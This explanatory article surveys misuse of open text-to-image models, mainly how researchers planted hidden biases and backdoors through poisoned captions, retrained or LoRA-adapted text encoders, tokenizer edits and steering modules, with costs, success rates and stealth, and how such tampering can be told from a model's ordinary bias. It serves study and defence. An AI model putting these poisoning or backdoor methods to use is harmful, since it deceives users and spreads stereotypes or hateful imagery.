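# Misuse of open text-to-image models: planted bias, evaded safety filters and copied works

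## What is an open text-to-image model, and what counts as misusing one?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some of these models, such as Midjourney, run only on their makers' servers, and users can't download them. With an open model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers the network learned in training, and then run and alter them. Stable Diffusion made this common in 2022. The Munich research group CompVis published the model's first version with a list of misuses borrowed from an earlier model's documentation. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* names, among others, deliberately spreading stereotypes, showing people sexual images without their consent, depicting extreme gore, and sharing copyrighted material against its terms.

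Those entries cover most of what researchers and courts have since dealt with. People can plant a bias in a model that others will use, get around the filters meant to block harmful images, or reproduce protected work. Each kind of misuse acts on a different part of the system.

### From prompt to picture

The model card's sample prompt is "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars". The text encoder first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers that will guide the picture. Stable Diffusion v1 uses an encoder from CLIP, a system that OpenAI had trained earlier to match pictures with captions. The Stable Diffusion team used the encoder without changing it.

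A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Early diffusion models did this directly on the pixels, which was slow. Training the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) instead removed noise from a smaller representation of the picture, called the latent. They first trained a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress a picture into this grid of numbers and expand it again. In Stable Diffusion v1, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers and its latent holds 16,384, which is 48 times fewer.

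The astronaut image begins as a latent-sized grid of random numbers. A network called the denoiser estimates how much of the grid is noise, a small algorithm called the scheduler removes some of it, and the two repeat this, often 50 times. In each round, a mechanism called cross-attention applies the prompt by computing how much weight each token gets in each region of the unfinished picture. After the last round, a decoder expands the latent into pixels in a single pass.

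The denoiser learned to do this from captioned pictures. During training, a program turns a picture into its latent, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy version $z_t$, and has the network guess the noise with the caption $y$ as a hint. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

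Here $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser, and $t$ marks how far the noising has gone. The formula has no term for whether the images paired with a caption are typical, fair or lawfully obtained. If every astronaut in the training set were a man, associating astronauts with men would make the denoiser's predictions more accurate.

The safety check comes last. Stable Diffusion v1-4 has a companion program, the Safety Checker, which compares the finished picture with a fixed set of not-safe-for-work concepts, according to the copy of the model's documentation hosted by DeepInfra. The astronaut picture passes this check. In CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository, the checker has its own folder and a 1.22-gigabyte weights file. The denoiser does not depend on it. Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, a tutorial for the most common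 software for running these models, describes the pipeline as a bundle of components that users can take apart and reassemble.

An attacker plants a bias before any of this happens, through the training pictures or by directly changing the weights of the denoiser or the text encoder. The user who types the astronaut prompt has no reason to suspect it. Filter evasion targets checks on the prompt or the finished picture, as well as developers' attempts to train a subject out of the weights. Copying depends on what the weights have retained from the training pictures. CompVis took no extra steps to remove duplicate images from the training data for the first Stable Diffusion, and reported "some degree of memorization" of those images.

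### The open models in use in 2026

Many newer models replace classic diffusion with flow matching. A University of Virginia (2026) guide describes flow matching as a variant that learns straight paths from noise to image and so needs fewer steps. The stages of image generation stay in much the same order.

The main recent families are Black Forest Labs' FLUX, Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Tencent's HunyuanImage. Their models grew large for a while. A comparison in *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists FLUX.2-dev at 32 billion parameters (the individual weights), the first Qwen-Image at 20 billion and HunyuanImage 3.0 at 80 billion. It also lists compressed versions of FLUX.2 that take 4 denoising steps instead of the base versions' 50.

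The autumn 2026 releases are smaller. In September, Alibaba put Qwen-Image-2.1, which has 7 billion parameters in its image generator, on public download sites (TechNode, *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing*, 2026). It makes a picture in under 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card, according to Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026). Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) followed in October with 5.6 billion parameters and a version that fits on a consumer card with 8 gigabytes of memory. In the company's own tests, it ranked above larger open models and two closed ones.

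People do not always build on the newest models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined shared models whose descriptions advertise output that download sites prohibit or restrict, and recorded the base model behind each where the developer named one. Illustrious was the most common base, with 7,917 models, followed by the original Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 with 4,812 and Pony with 4,779. Illustrious and Pony are both community descendants of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. FLUX.1 had 1,844 and Qwen-Image 148. Because the sample covers harmful models, it probably overstates the families that hobbyists favour for adult and cartoon images, but it shows that old releases can stay in use long after newer ones appear. A defence that exists only in the latest models therefore misses much of what people run.

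### What changes when the weights are public

Black Forest Labs offers FLUX 3 Image Klein both as a download and as a paid service, starting at just under a cent per image. Customers of the service send prompts to the company's computers, so the company can refuse a prompt, check the picture before returning it, close the account, or replace the model overnight. Someone who downloads the weights runs the code themselves and can remove any safety check.

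Cai, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured part of this difference in *Ethical-Lens* by giving toxic prompts to four open models and to DALL·E 3, a hosted model from OpenAI. Without added protection, the open models blocked none of the prompts. DALL·E 3 blocked about 10 percent, and 28 percent in another comparison, so the rate depends heavily on the test set. Its pictures also scored as less harmful than the open models' pictures. These models are now old, but open and hosted models still differ in who controls the checks.

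The second change is that the user can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a smaller set of images. Training the original Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time by its developers' estimate, more than nearly anyone could obtain. Fine-tuning needs far less because it starts from the finished weights. Developers of open models advertise that users can fine-tune them. Black Forest Labs, for example, released a base version of its October model specifically for fine-tuning, and outside training tools were ready on the first day.

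Users can also publish their altered models, which others can download and alter again. Several people may have changed a model before it reaches someone who only wants to generate images, and that person can seldom find out what changes each of them made.

Finally, nobody can force users of an open model to update it. The developer can release a better version and ask people to switch, but the old copies keep working. By contrast, when a hosted model has a flaw, its operator fixes it once and every customer gets the fix.

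Licences fill this gap only partly. The first Stable Diffusion was released under a "responsible AI" licence. *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* noted that Alibaba dropped the permissive Apache 2.0 licence of its earlier image model when it released Qwen-Image-2.1. A licence can give a developer grounds to act against someone who breaks it, but it does nothing to the program on that person's computer.

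### Checkpoints, add-ons, poisoning and backdoors

A checkpoint is a complete set of a model's weights, saved as a file. CompVis released four checkpoints of the first Stable Diffusion, v1-1 to v1-4, each saved after a different course of training.

A LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a small add-on file that changes what a base model draws without replacing the model. An illustrator might train one on thirty of their own watercolours and load it whenever they want that style. The file is small because it stores a compressed correction to the weights. If a layer has a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, it holds a million numbers. A LoRA can approximate the change to that table as the product of a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table, which together hold 16,000 numbers. Among the harmful models that Wang and colleagues collected, 22,806 were LoRAs and 1,141 were checkpoints.

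People share both kinds of file on model hubs such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Civitai mainly hosts image models, and visitors can look through sample pictures and download the LoRA that produced them. Hugging Face hosts AI models of all types.

Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to training data to change what the trained model does. For example, someone could slip several hundred photographs of one brand of cola into a public dataset, each captioned "a cold drink".

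A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a character or a combination of words. For example, a model might draw ordinary streets for most prompts but add the same company's billboard whenever the prompt contains the word "sunny".

Poisoning is a way of changing a model, and a backdoor is one possible result. An attacker who has the weights can also build a backdoor by editing them directly, without poisoned data. Poisoning doesn't always involve a trigger, since it can change the pictures a model makes for everyone. Trigger words also have ordinary uses. Many LoRAs respond to a particular word, and the developer normally prints it in the description so that people can use it, whereas the user of a model with a backdoor does not know that the word does anything.

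### Who does the misusing, and who is harmed

The law is an awkward standard for defining misuse because it varies so much between countries. Wang and colleagues used the hubs' own rules. All seven hubs in their study that publish a policy prohibit or restrict infringement of intellectual property and the use of real people's likenesses. Five do the same for political misinformation, and one for false medical information. These rules make it possible to count misuse, but they also restrict some content that is legal in many places, such as adult nudity. The study also classified models by what their descriptions advertise, so it would miss a bias that a model's creator kept hidden.

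Whoever plants a bias in a model by tampering with its data or weights is misusing the technology, and the model's user is deceived. The bias can also harm the group that the pictures demean, or an audience that mistakes a paid message for a neutral illustration. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) places racial and gender bias under discrimination and keeps "harmful misuse" as a separate category. That makes sense for bias that a model absorbs from its training data by accident, but bias planted on purpose belongs in both categories.

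In filter evasion, the user is the one misusing the model, and does so knowingly. The people harmed are usually others, such as someone whose face appears in a sexual image or someone who receives the image without wanting it. A defence against planted bias can count on the user's cooperation, since the user would want to know about the bias, but a defence against evasion has to work against the user, who controls the computer.

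Copying can be deliberate or accidental. Some people train a LoRA on one artist's work to imitate it. Others type an innocent prompt and get back a near copy of a training photograph without recognising it. The artist or photographer may lose income in either case, but in the second the user may also face an unexpected legal problem. Bird and colleagues therefore list users among the parties with a stake in copyright infringement, along with the people whose work went into the training data.

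### Three grades of evidence

Bird and colleagues also sorted the risks in their review into "anticipated" ones, which researchers had mostly predicted, and "observed" ones, which someone had investigated empirically. The distinction is useful, but "observed" is too broad for open models because it covers both experiments on a researcher's own computer and injuries to real people. A risk can have plenty of experimental evidence without any evidence that it has injured someone. It is better to use three grades: predicted, shown in experiments, and known to have injured real people.

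The first is the laboratory demonstration, in which researchers build an attack or a defence, run it on a model they control and report how often it works. This shows that something is possible, and sometimes how few resources it takes, but not whether anyone outside the laboratory has done it.

The second grade is measurement, which means counting what people share or use, such as models on a hub, downloads, or images in a public gallery. These counts show that the material exists and that people want it. They are much weaker evidence of consequences, because a download counter does not record what images the downloader went on to generate.

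The third grade is an incident or a court finding, where a police force, a regulator, a judge or a careful journalist has established that a particular model caused a particular harm to someone. No other grade ties a model to actual harm. It is also the narrowest grade, because a judgment settles one dispute under one country's law, and known incidents are only those that somebody noticed and reported. A short list of incidents is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare.

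A single study can provide more than one grade of evidence. Wang and colleagues counted models by reading their descriptions, which is measurement. They then generated pictures with 170 of those models to check the descriptions, which is a laboratory test.

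## How can someone plant a chosen bias in a model that others will use?

Most evidence on planted bias comes from laboratory demonstrations in which researchers tampered with models and counted how often the feature they wanted appeared in the pictures.

To plant a bias, an attacker links something users will type to content they did not ask for. The attacker can make this link in the text encoder, in the captioned pictures used to train the model, or in an extra component added between the encoder and the denoiser.

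### Changing what the text encoder makes of a prompt

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes the first attack of this kind, which involved retraining only the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Encoders are a convenient target because developers reuse them in many systems, usually without further training, so a backdoor doesn't have to survive later changes.

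They began with two identical copies of the encoder and froze one as a reference. They trained the other to produce the same numbers as the reference for ordinary prompts. When a prompt contained the trigger, it had to produce the numbers that the reference gives for a different prompt, which the attacker chose. In one example, a user asks for boats on a lake and gets a picture of the singer Rick Astley, because the unchanged denoiser receives numbers that describe him.

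The trigger in that example is a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter but is stored as a different character. Emojis, acronyms and whole words also worked. Planting one backdoor took under two minutes on a single graphics processor. An encoder with 32 backdoors still did almost as well as the original on a standard image-recognition test, so someone who checked only general quality would see little wrong.

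A backdoor can also change one attribute and leave most of the picture alone. Struppek and colleagues turned photographs black and white this way, and attached chosen attributes to the word "male". This is the version relevant to bias, because the user still gets roughly what they asked for. The method sometimes failed on subjects with a distinctive look, such as celebrities.

A lookalike letter is a poor trigger for reaching ordinary users, though. Hardly anyone types a Cyrillic character into an English prompt by accident, so the attacker needs a way to insert it, such as a tool that offers to improve people's prompts. A simple scan for non-Latin characters would also catch it. An everyday word avoids both problems because users type it themselves and the scan wouldn't flag it.

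### Two ordinary words and an incomplete caption

In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) planted a bias through the training pictures and used everyday words as triggers. In their main example, the combination of "president" and "writing" triggers the planted feature, a bald president wearing a red tie.

Someone can plant a bias through the captions of the training images. A picture of a bald man in a red tie at a desk might have the caption "a president writing a letter", which is true but doesn't mention the baldness or the tie. During training, the model has only the caption's words to connect with the picture, so it learns to associate those words with baldness and red ties.

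Earlier poisoning attacks mostly paired pictures with wrong captions, such as a cat labelled as a dog. People who assemble training sets can catch many of these by automatically checking whether picture and caption match. The incomplete captions mostly pass this check because everything they mention is in the picture. About 78 percent of the pairs that Naseh and colleagues generated met the matching threshold used to build LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned web images.

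To confine the bias to prompts with both words, they trained the model on 400 poisoned pictures along with ordinary pictures whose captions had only one of the words. The ordinary pictures teach the model that neither word alone goes with the planted feature.

An attacker would struggle to find 400 suitable pictures on the web. LAION-400M has 1,005 captions that mention both "president" and "writing", but only one of the pictures showed a bald president in a red tie. Seven captions mentioned both "professor" and "cinematic", but none of the pictures showed a female professor, the feature wanted in that case. Naseh and colleagues therefore used the language model GPT-4 to write prompts and Midjourney to generate the pictures. They needed about 500 attempts, at two to three cents each, to get 400 usable results. Adding $2.80 for GPT-4, they put the total at roughly $12 to $18. A year later,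 the retitled conference version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), gave $10 to $15. The itemised estimate leaves out the computer time for fine-tuning, but even with that added, cost is unlikely to stop anyone.

### How strong the planted bias is, and how well hidden

Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of models and generated more than 200,000 images according to the paper's introduction, or over a million according to its conclusion. They first generated 1,000 images from each poisoned model using a single short prompt. On average, about 94 percent of the images showed the planted feature.

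The second test is more informative because people don't all type the same short prompt. For each pair of words, it used 300 prompts of different lengths and 20 pictures per prompt from both the poisoned and the clean model, or 6,000 pictures from each. A vision-language model, LLaVA, checked each picture for the feature, and the bias rate is the share of pictures where it answered yes. On 500 pictures that people also labelled, LLaVA's answers matched the human labels 97.6 percent of the time for skin colour and 90.4 percent for whether there was a top hat.

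The table gives the bias rates from this test, first for the clean model and then for the poisoned one. The first three rows are for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and the others are for Stable Diffusion 2.

| Trigger words | Planted feature | Both words | Increase | First word alone | Second word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president + writing | bald, red tie | 12.0% → 64.6% | 5.4× | 8.5% → 18.6% | 0.3% → 1.0% |
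| Chinese + eating | old person | 43.9% → 68.8% | 1.6× | 32.1% → 42.6% | 23.1% → 29.8% |
| professor + cinematic | woman | 8.58% → 68.5% | 8.0× | 14.7% → 59.7% | 15.8% → 37.9% |
| president + writing | yellow wall | 13.5% → 50.2% | 3.7× | 19.4% → 20.4% | 20.4% → 22.9% |
| doctor + reading | dark skin | 18.2% → 80.8% | 4.4× | 16.6% → 33.9% | 9.8% → 31.1% |
| Einstein + writing | top hat | 6.9% → 47.4% | 6.9× | 7.8% → 13.4% | 5.4% → 6.4% |

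The paper's abstract claims that the attack increases bias four- to eightfold. Four of the six rows fit. The yellow wall falls just short, and "Chinese" plus "eating" is nowhere near. The clean SDXL already drew an old person in 43.9 percent of those pictures, so a fourfold rise was arithmetically impossible, and the attack added 25 percentage points where it added 60 for the professors. Multiples look most impressive for features that are rare to begin with. (They also make no distinction between a yellow wall and a demographic stereotype, which would matter a good deal to the people in the pictures.)

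The claim that the bias is hard to detect is weaker than the claim about its size. It rests partly on the bias having two trigger words, so that a defender would have to guess the right pair out of an enormous number. This mostly fails for the professors, because "professor" alone raised the share of women from 14.7 to 59.7 percent, and adding "cinematic" raised it only to 68.5. Averaged over the two words, the single-word rate rose from 15.25 to 48.8 percent. Someone who asked this model and the original SDXL for a few dozen professors would probably notice the difference without trying "cinematic". Naseh and colleagues list this as a limitation. "Doctor" and "reading" also each at least doubled the rate of bias on their own. The pairs with "president" and "Einstein" have much less of this problem.

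The other part of the stealth argument is that the pictures still match their prompts. On an automatic score of how well picture and text agree, the poisoned SDXL got 19.7 for presidents writing and the clean one got 19.8. This is good evidence that the attack doesn't spoil the pictures, but not that users fail to notice the bias. Naseh and colleagues reason that users overlook details they never asked about, but they did not test this on users. Their reasoning seems plausible for a single picture, but a user who generates twenty presidents and gets about thirteen bald men in red ties may become suspicious.

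The bias survives dilution quite well. Naseh and colleagues mixed the 400 poisoned pictures into fine-tuning sets of up to 200,000, and the bias rate stayed well above the clean model's even in the largest set, where the poisoned pictures made up 0.2 percent. They also trained two poisoned models, those for "doctor" and "Einstein", further on up to 50,000 clean pictures. The bias shrank as the number of clean pictures grew but did not go away. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore can't count on their own training to remove the bias.

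### Four ways to reach the training data

Naseh and colleagues describe four ways for an attacker to get poisoned pictures into a model:

- An insider at a developer adds them to the training set.
- A company that offers a model or an image service adds them itself, to spread a message.
- Someone fine-tunes an open model on a poisoned set and publishes the result on a model hub.
- Someone posts the pictures on the web and waits for a developer's crawler to collect them.

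The hub is the easiest of these routes for an outsider. The attacker trains the model, checks that the bias works and uploads the file, without needing access to anyone else's systems. The difficulty is getting people to download it.

Poisoning through web crawling could reach far more people, since one poisoned base model would pass the bias on to everything that others build from it, but this route has the least evidence. The dilution test used a finished model and at most 200,000 pictures. In a collection the size of LAION-400M, 400 poisoned pictures would be one in a million. Rare combinations of words might help the attacker, because there would be few clean pictures to counteract the poisoned ones, but the experiments did not test anything near that scale.

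### Putting brands into pictures

Advertising is an obvious motive for planting a bias, and the first study of it predates the work on demographic features. In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) imagined a fast-food chain paying a technology company to show its branding whenever a user's prompt includes the word "burger". They tied "burger" to McDonald's, "coffee" to Starbucks and "drink" to Coca-Cola, and tested this on the open models Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF.

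An attacker can intervene in the tokenizer, the text encoder or the denoiser. The simplest is the tokenizer, the program that turns the prompt into tokens. A few extra lines of code can swap or add tokens, so that when the user types "coffee", the model also receives a brand name. This changes no weights, and a knowledgeable person who reads the code will find it. Attacks on the text encoder or the denoiser fine-tune that component on 250 pictures per brand.

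A CLIP classifier then sorted the generated pictures into the branded product, the plain product or something else. It labelled 47 to 88 percent of them as the branded product, depending on the model and the attack. The clean models' rates work out to about 14 to 22 percent. The best result came from changing Stable Diffusion's encoder. On DeepFloyd-IF, however, the crude tokenizer attack beat both kinds of fine-tuning, at 87.5 percent, which suggests that the model had already learned the brands from its original training data and a small change was enough to bring them out. The abstract's claim of "more than five times the usual" bias holds for two of the nine combinations of model and attack.

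The results also depend on how the brand is detected. When an automatic captioning program described the same pictures, it named the brand in only 8 to 39 percent of them. A classifier that has to pick from three labels may choose "Starbucks" because of a green cup, while a captioning program that can use any words would write "a cup of coffee". The captioning measure is arguably more relevant to an advertiser, because a logo that nobody recognises has little value.

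In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), the same group also built an "extreme" version of these models that could produce branded objects even when the prompt had no trigger word. Later researchers aimed specifically for this effect.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, began by fine-tuning SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. When they then asked for things like "a cozy campfire scene", the toy was in every picture. The mechanism is the same as in Naseh and colleagues' president example, except that the toy appeared with every caption in the set rather than with two particular words, so the model came to include it whatever the prompt.

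Jang and colleagues built an automatic system that adds a small logo to existing pictures and leaves the captions unchanged. The system finds a natural spot for the logo and matches it to the picture's style. They tested it with eight logos the model had never seen and six real ones, and reported high success rates without any trigger.

This attack requires no access to anyone's model. The attacker uploads an attractive collection of pictures to a data-sharing site, and other people download it, train on it and publish the resulting models. The person whose name is on the tampered model is then one of the victims. Because the attack uses no trigger, the logo appears for every user, which is good for advertising but also gives every user a chance to notice it.

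### Hateful pictures from harmless prompts

A planted association can be obvious. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023; published at USENIX Security in 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues made Stable Diffusion 2 generate hateful memes from the prompt "a photo of a cat". The user types nothing improper and doesn't want such a picture.

Wu and colleagues chose four memes, among them Pepe the Frog and an antisemitic caricature called the Happy Merchant. Memes like these are harder for software to recognise than nudity or gore, because understanding them requires knowing where they come from. Stable Diffusion's safety checker treats Pepe as safe. The researchers point out that an attacker could pick a prompt that the targeted community is likely to use, such as one for a kippah, the Jewish head covering. They chose not to test that prompt with the antisemitic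 meme, to avoid giving anyone the result.

Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded for all four memes with 20 poisoned pictures, and for some of them with only five. Naseh and colleagues used 400 for a more delicate task: adding one feature to an otherwise correct picture, and only for certain pairs of words. Wu and colleagues' attack replaces the whole picture, and its captions are plainly false, calling a meme a photo of a cat.

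The brute-force approach also made the attack noticeable, because it affected other prompts. A model that had learned to draw the Happy Merchant for "cat" also drew it for "dog", "truck" and "airplane". To find out why, Wu and colleagues had the clean model draw each of these things and measured how similar the pictures were. Even the pictures of cats and trucks were about 60 percent similar by this measure. The closer a prompt was to the poisoned one, the more the meme spread to it.

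Poisoning also made the model's images worse in general. It raised the model's score from about 40 to 92 on a standard measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. A company testing such a model before launching a service would have good reason to reject it.

An attacker can undo most of this spread to other prompts. Wu and colleagues added one correctly captioned picture of a dog to the 20 poisoned pictures. The prompt "dog" then produced dogs again, trucks and airplanes recovered too, and the quality score fell to about 49. "Cat" still produced the meme, slightly less faithfully than before. Defenders should still look for this spread, because it can expose a careless attack, but its absence does little to rule out a careful one.

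Wu and colleagues cite a language model as evidence that tampered files can get onto a hub. Someone altered the model to repeat one false fact while answering other questions normally, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Someone could presumably upload a tampered image model the same way.

### Pushing every prompt in one direction

A viewer could point to any of the features described so far, such as a tie, a logo or a cartoon frog. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead tried to change the mood of pictures, making them a little gloomier or more cheerful in whatever way suited the scene. A gloomier portrait might have a stiffer expression, and a gloomier landscape a darker sky.

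They did this without retraining the image model. A language model wrote 200 neutral prompts about people and then rewrote each one by adding adjectives with the desired mood. "A woman sits at a table" might become "a weary woman sits at a bare table". The text encoder turns both versions into numbers, and subtracting one from the other gives the change that the adjectives made. Averaging over all the pairs cancels much of what is particular to each sentence and leaves a general direction, $d$, that stands for the mood. A small added module then shifts the numbers for every prompt the user types:

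$$\tilde v = v + m(v)\odot d, \qquad d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_i^{\text{biased}} - v_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the encoder's output for the user's prompt, and $\tilde v$ is what the denoiser receives instead. The factor $m(v)$ sets how strongly each part of the direction applies to that prompt, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Without $m(v)$, every prompt would get the same shift, which would be too large for some and too small for others.

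On Stable Diffusion 2.1, LLaVA rated 80.2 percent of the altered pictures more negative than the originals. When it compared two untouched pictures, it gave that answer 14.4 percent of the time, which is best read as background noise. The fixed push without $m(v)$ scored slightly higher, at 82.2 percent, but changed the pictures more. Writing the gloomy adjectives straight into the prompt scored 89.1 percent and changed them most. The attacker therefore accepts a slightly weaker bias to make it less noticeable. Huang and colleagues derived the direction from sentences about people, but it also made 95.1 percent of animal pictures more negative.

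Unlike Naseh and colleagues, they tested concealment on people. In their small study, each of 24 participants saw 20 pairs of pictures, with an original and an altered version in each pair. When asked which picture was more likely to contain a planted bias, participants picked the altered one 35.8 percent of the time and the original 35.7 percent, and were unsure the rest of the time. When asked which was more negative, they picked the altered one 67.3 percent of the time and the original 8.9 percent. They noticed the change in mood but did not see it as a sign of tampering. Real users would find the tampering even harder to spot, because they never see the original beside the altered picture.

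Huang and colleagues suggest that seeing many slightly gloomy pictures over a long period could change what people think, but they did not test this.

Two existing methods for reducing bias in image models barely helped, leaving the rate at 78.2 and 79.6 percent. Both work on the text encoder's output and were meant for ordinary biases such as gender, which are easier to link to particular words.

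The module is probably most dangerous in a hosted service, where the operator could switch it on for users in one country and off for everyone else. In an open model, it has to be included in the download as an extra component, and someone who compares the files with the original release could find it.

### Do the attacks work on newer models?

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, which have a single text encoder. Later models often have several. Stable Diffusion 3 has three, with about 5.6 billion parameters in total, and it was unclear whether corrupting one would be enough if the others still encoded the prompt correctly.

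Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, tried altering every combination of a model's three encoders. To replace the whole picture reliably, an attacker needed all three, which succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the two smaller ones. Swapping one object for another worked every time with a single encoder, and changing the style worked with two. Changing what people in the picture were doing was the hardest, at 76 percent even with all three. Having more encoders therefore makes it harder to replace the whole picture, but gives little protection against the small changes that suit a planted bias.

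The backdoor can also be small. Instead of retraining the encoders, Chen and colleagues trained LoRAs for them, amounting to at most 0.2 percent of the encoders' parameters, and got success rates within about a percentage point of those from retraining. A backdoor of this kind would therefore come in a format that users of model hubs already know. The tests were fairly small, with 50 prompts for some of the attacks, and the targets were things like cats, cups and pencil sketches, with none involving race or politics.

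Older attacks do not always work as well on newer models. Chen and colleagues tested two of them on replacing one object with another. EvilEdit, which *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes as planting a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without training or data, succeeded every time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 46 percent of the time on SDXL. The other attack, which misuses a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, fell from 92 to 6 percent. The LoRA method succeeded every time on both models. The SDXL results matter because the widely used Illustrious and Pony models are derived from SDXL.

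Huang and colleagues' module also works on later models, though less consistently. On FLUX, the share of pictures that LLaVA rated more negative rose from 8 to about 65 percent. But the share rated more positive also rose, from 21 to 34 percent, so the module seems to have shifted a third of the pictures in the wrong direction.

An open model may pass through several hands, with each person adding a backdoor of their own. *Awakening the Hydra* studies this situation, which single-attack experiments leave out, and finds that the backdoors can interfere with one another. An attacker who uploads a working backdoor therefore can't be sure that it will still work after others have altered the model. This interference offers a little protection, but defenders can't rely on it.

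*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes an attack that adds a conditional shift to the source code of the text encoders. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so a user who compares the weights file with the official one will find no difference. It resembles Huang and colleagues' module, except that it acts only when the prompt contains a trigger. The experiments covered Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, with nudity and violence as the planted content.

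## How can a planted bias be told from the bias a model already has?

Untampered models often draw most doctors as men, so finding this in a downloaded model is little evidence of tampering. To recognise a planted bias, a tester needs to know what the model would have drawn without it.

### How skewed untampered models are

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), an early audit, compared DALL·E 2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. It found that the demographics of the people pictured broadly matched US labour statistics, but that all three systems under-represented marginalised groups. The first version of the paper described an excess of white and male figures and ranked DALL·E 2 as the least diverse, followed by Stable Diffusion 2 and then the older 1.4.

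In the same year, Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion simple, neutral prompts. The pictures showed racial, gender and class stereotypes, and some linked particular groups with poverty and malnourishment, according to Naik and Nushi's *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023). *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that in the same study, explicitly asking for the opposite of the stereotype had only a limited effect.

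The skew varies a lot between models. Vice and colleagues used 369 prompts about an unspecified person, such as "a person wearing a watch", and had a captioning program describe the images. For Stable Diffusion, the captions mentioned a man 1,326 times and a woman 940 times. For Kandinsky, the counts were 2,033 and 536.

Newer open models are still biased. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), FLUX.1 drew men for 98 percent of prompts about high-income work and 79 percent of those about low-income work. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested several models on 12 occupations with gender-neutral prompts. The pictures showed athletes and doctors mostly as men, and nurses and models mostly as women. In most occupations, most of the people had light skin. Each model made only ten pictures per occupation, so the individual percentages are rough, but the pattern held across models.

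FLUX.1 does not always favour men, however. *BAFIS* (2026), which covered 151 occupations in English and German, found that the model favoured women's faces in one comparison and was nearly even in another. A single figure for FLUX.1's gender bias would therefore mean little without the prompts used to measure it. The preference for white skin was more consistent, appearing in every model and both languages.

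A larger audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), covers 27 systems, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. To try to separate the effects of different words, it gave every system the same sentence with each combination of 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations. It ran each combination five times, for 1,120 pictures per system. Further prompts left out one of the terms to show what the system draws by default. Five pictures are too few to judge one combination, since each picture moves the rate by 20 percentage points, so conclusions have to come from pooling many combinations.

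### What the bias is measured against

Most of these measurements have the same form. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, write it as the difference between how often a feature appears and how often it ought to:

$$\text{Bias}(c,a) = P(a \mid c) - P_{\text{desired}}(a \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is something in the prompt, such as "doctor", and $a$ is a feature the user did not ask for, such as being a man. The first term comes from counting pictures, but the second has to be chosen, and the choice can change the measured bias. Suppose a model draws women in 40 percent of its pictures of doctors. That share is 10 percentage points below an even split. If the comparison is instead with a country where 40 percent of doctors are women, the bias is zero, and if 60 percent are, the model's share is 20 points too low.

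This partly explains why audits differ on whether models exaggerate inequality or just reproduce it. Earlier work found more bias in the pictures than in US labour statistics, but *BAFIS* found no such increase over German statistics from 2024. That comparison is approximate because the German figures describe sectors of employment, which don't exactly match the 151 occupations.

*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) tracked how the gender of lawyers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 changed with the settings used to generate the pictures. Anyone comparing two models should therefore keep those settings the same. The paper did not use the training data as a reference, although this would show what the model added, because training captions differ too much from the prompts people type.

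The right reference in a search for tampering is the same model before the tampering, rather than any of these. In Naseh and colleagues' test with images of professors, the attack raised the share of women from 8.6 to 68.5 percent. Measured against an even split, the clean model is off by 41 points and the tampered one by only 18, so a conventional fairness audit would rate the tampered model as the better of the two. Comparing the two models with each other exposes the attack, because they differ by 60 points.

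The base model is not always available for comparison, because a model on a hub may descend from several others. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes who appears in the pictures. Someone who trains a model on Korean fashion photography will get more Korean faces without any hidden purpose. A tester who finds a difference from the base model therefore needs other evidence to tell whether anyone intended it.

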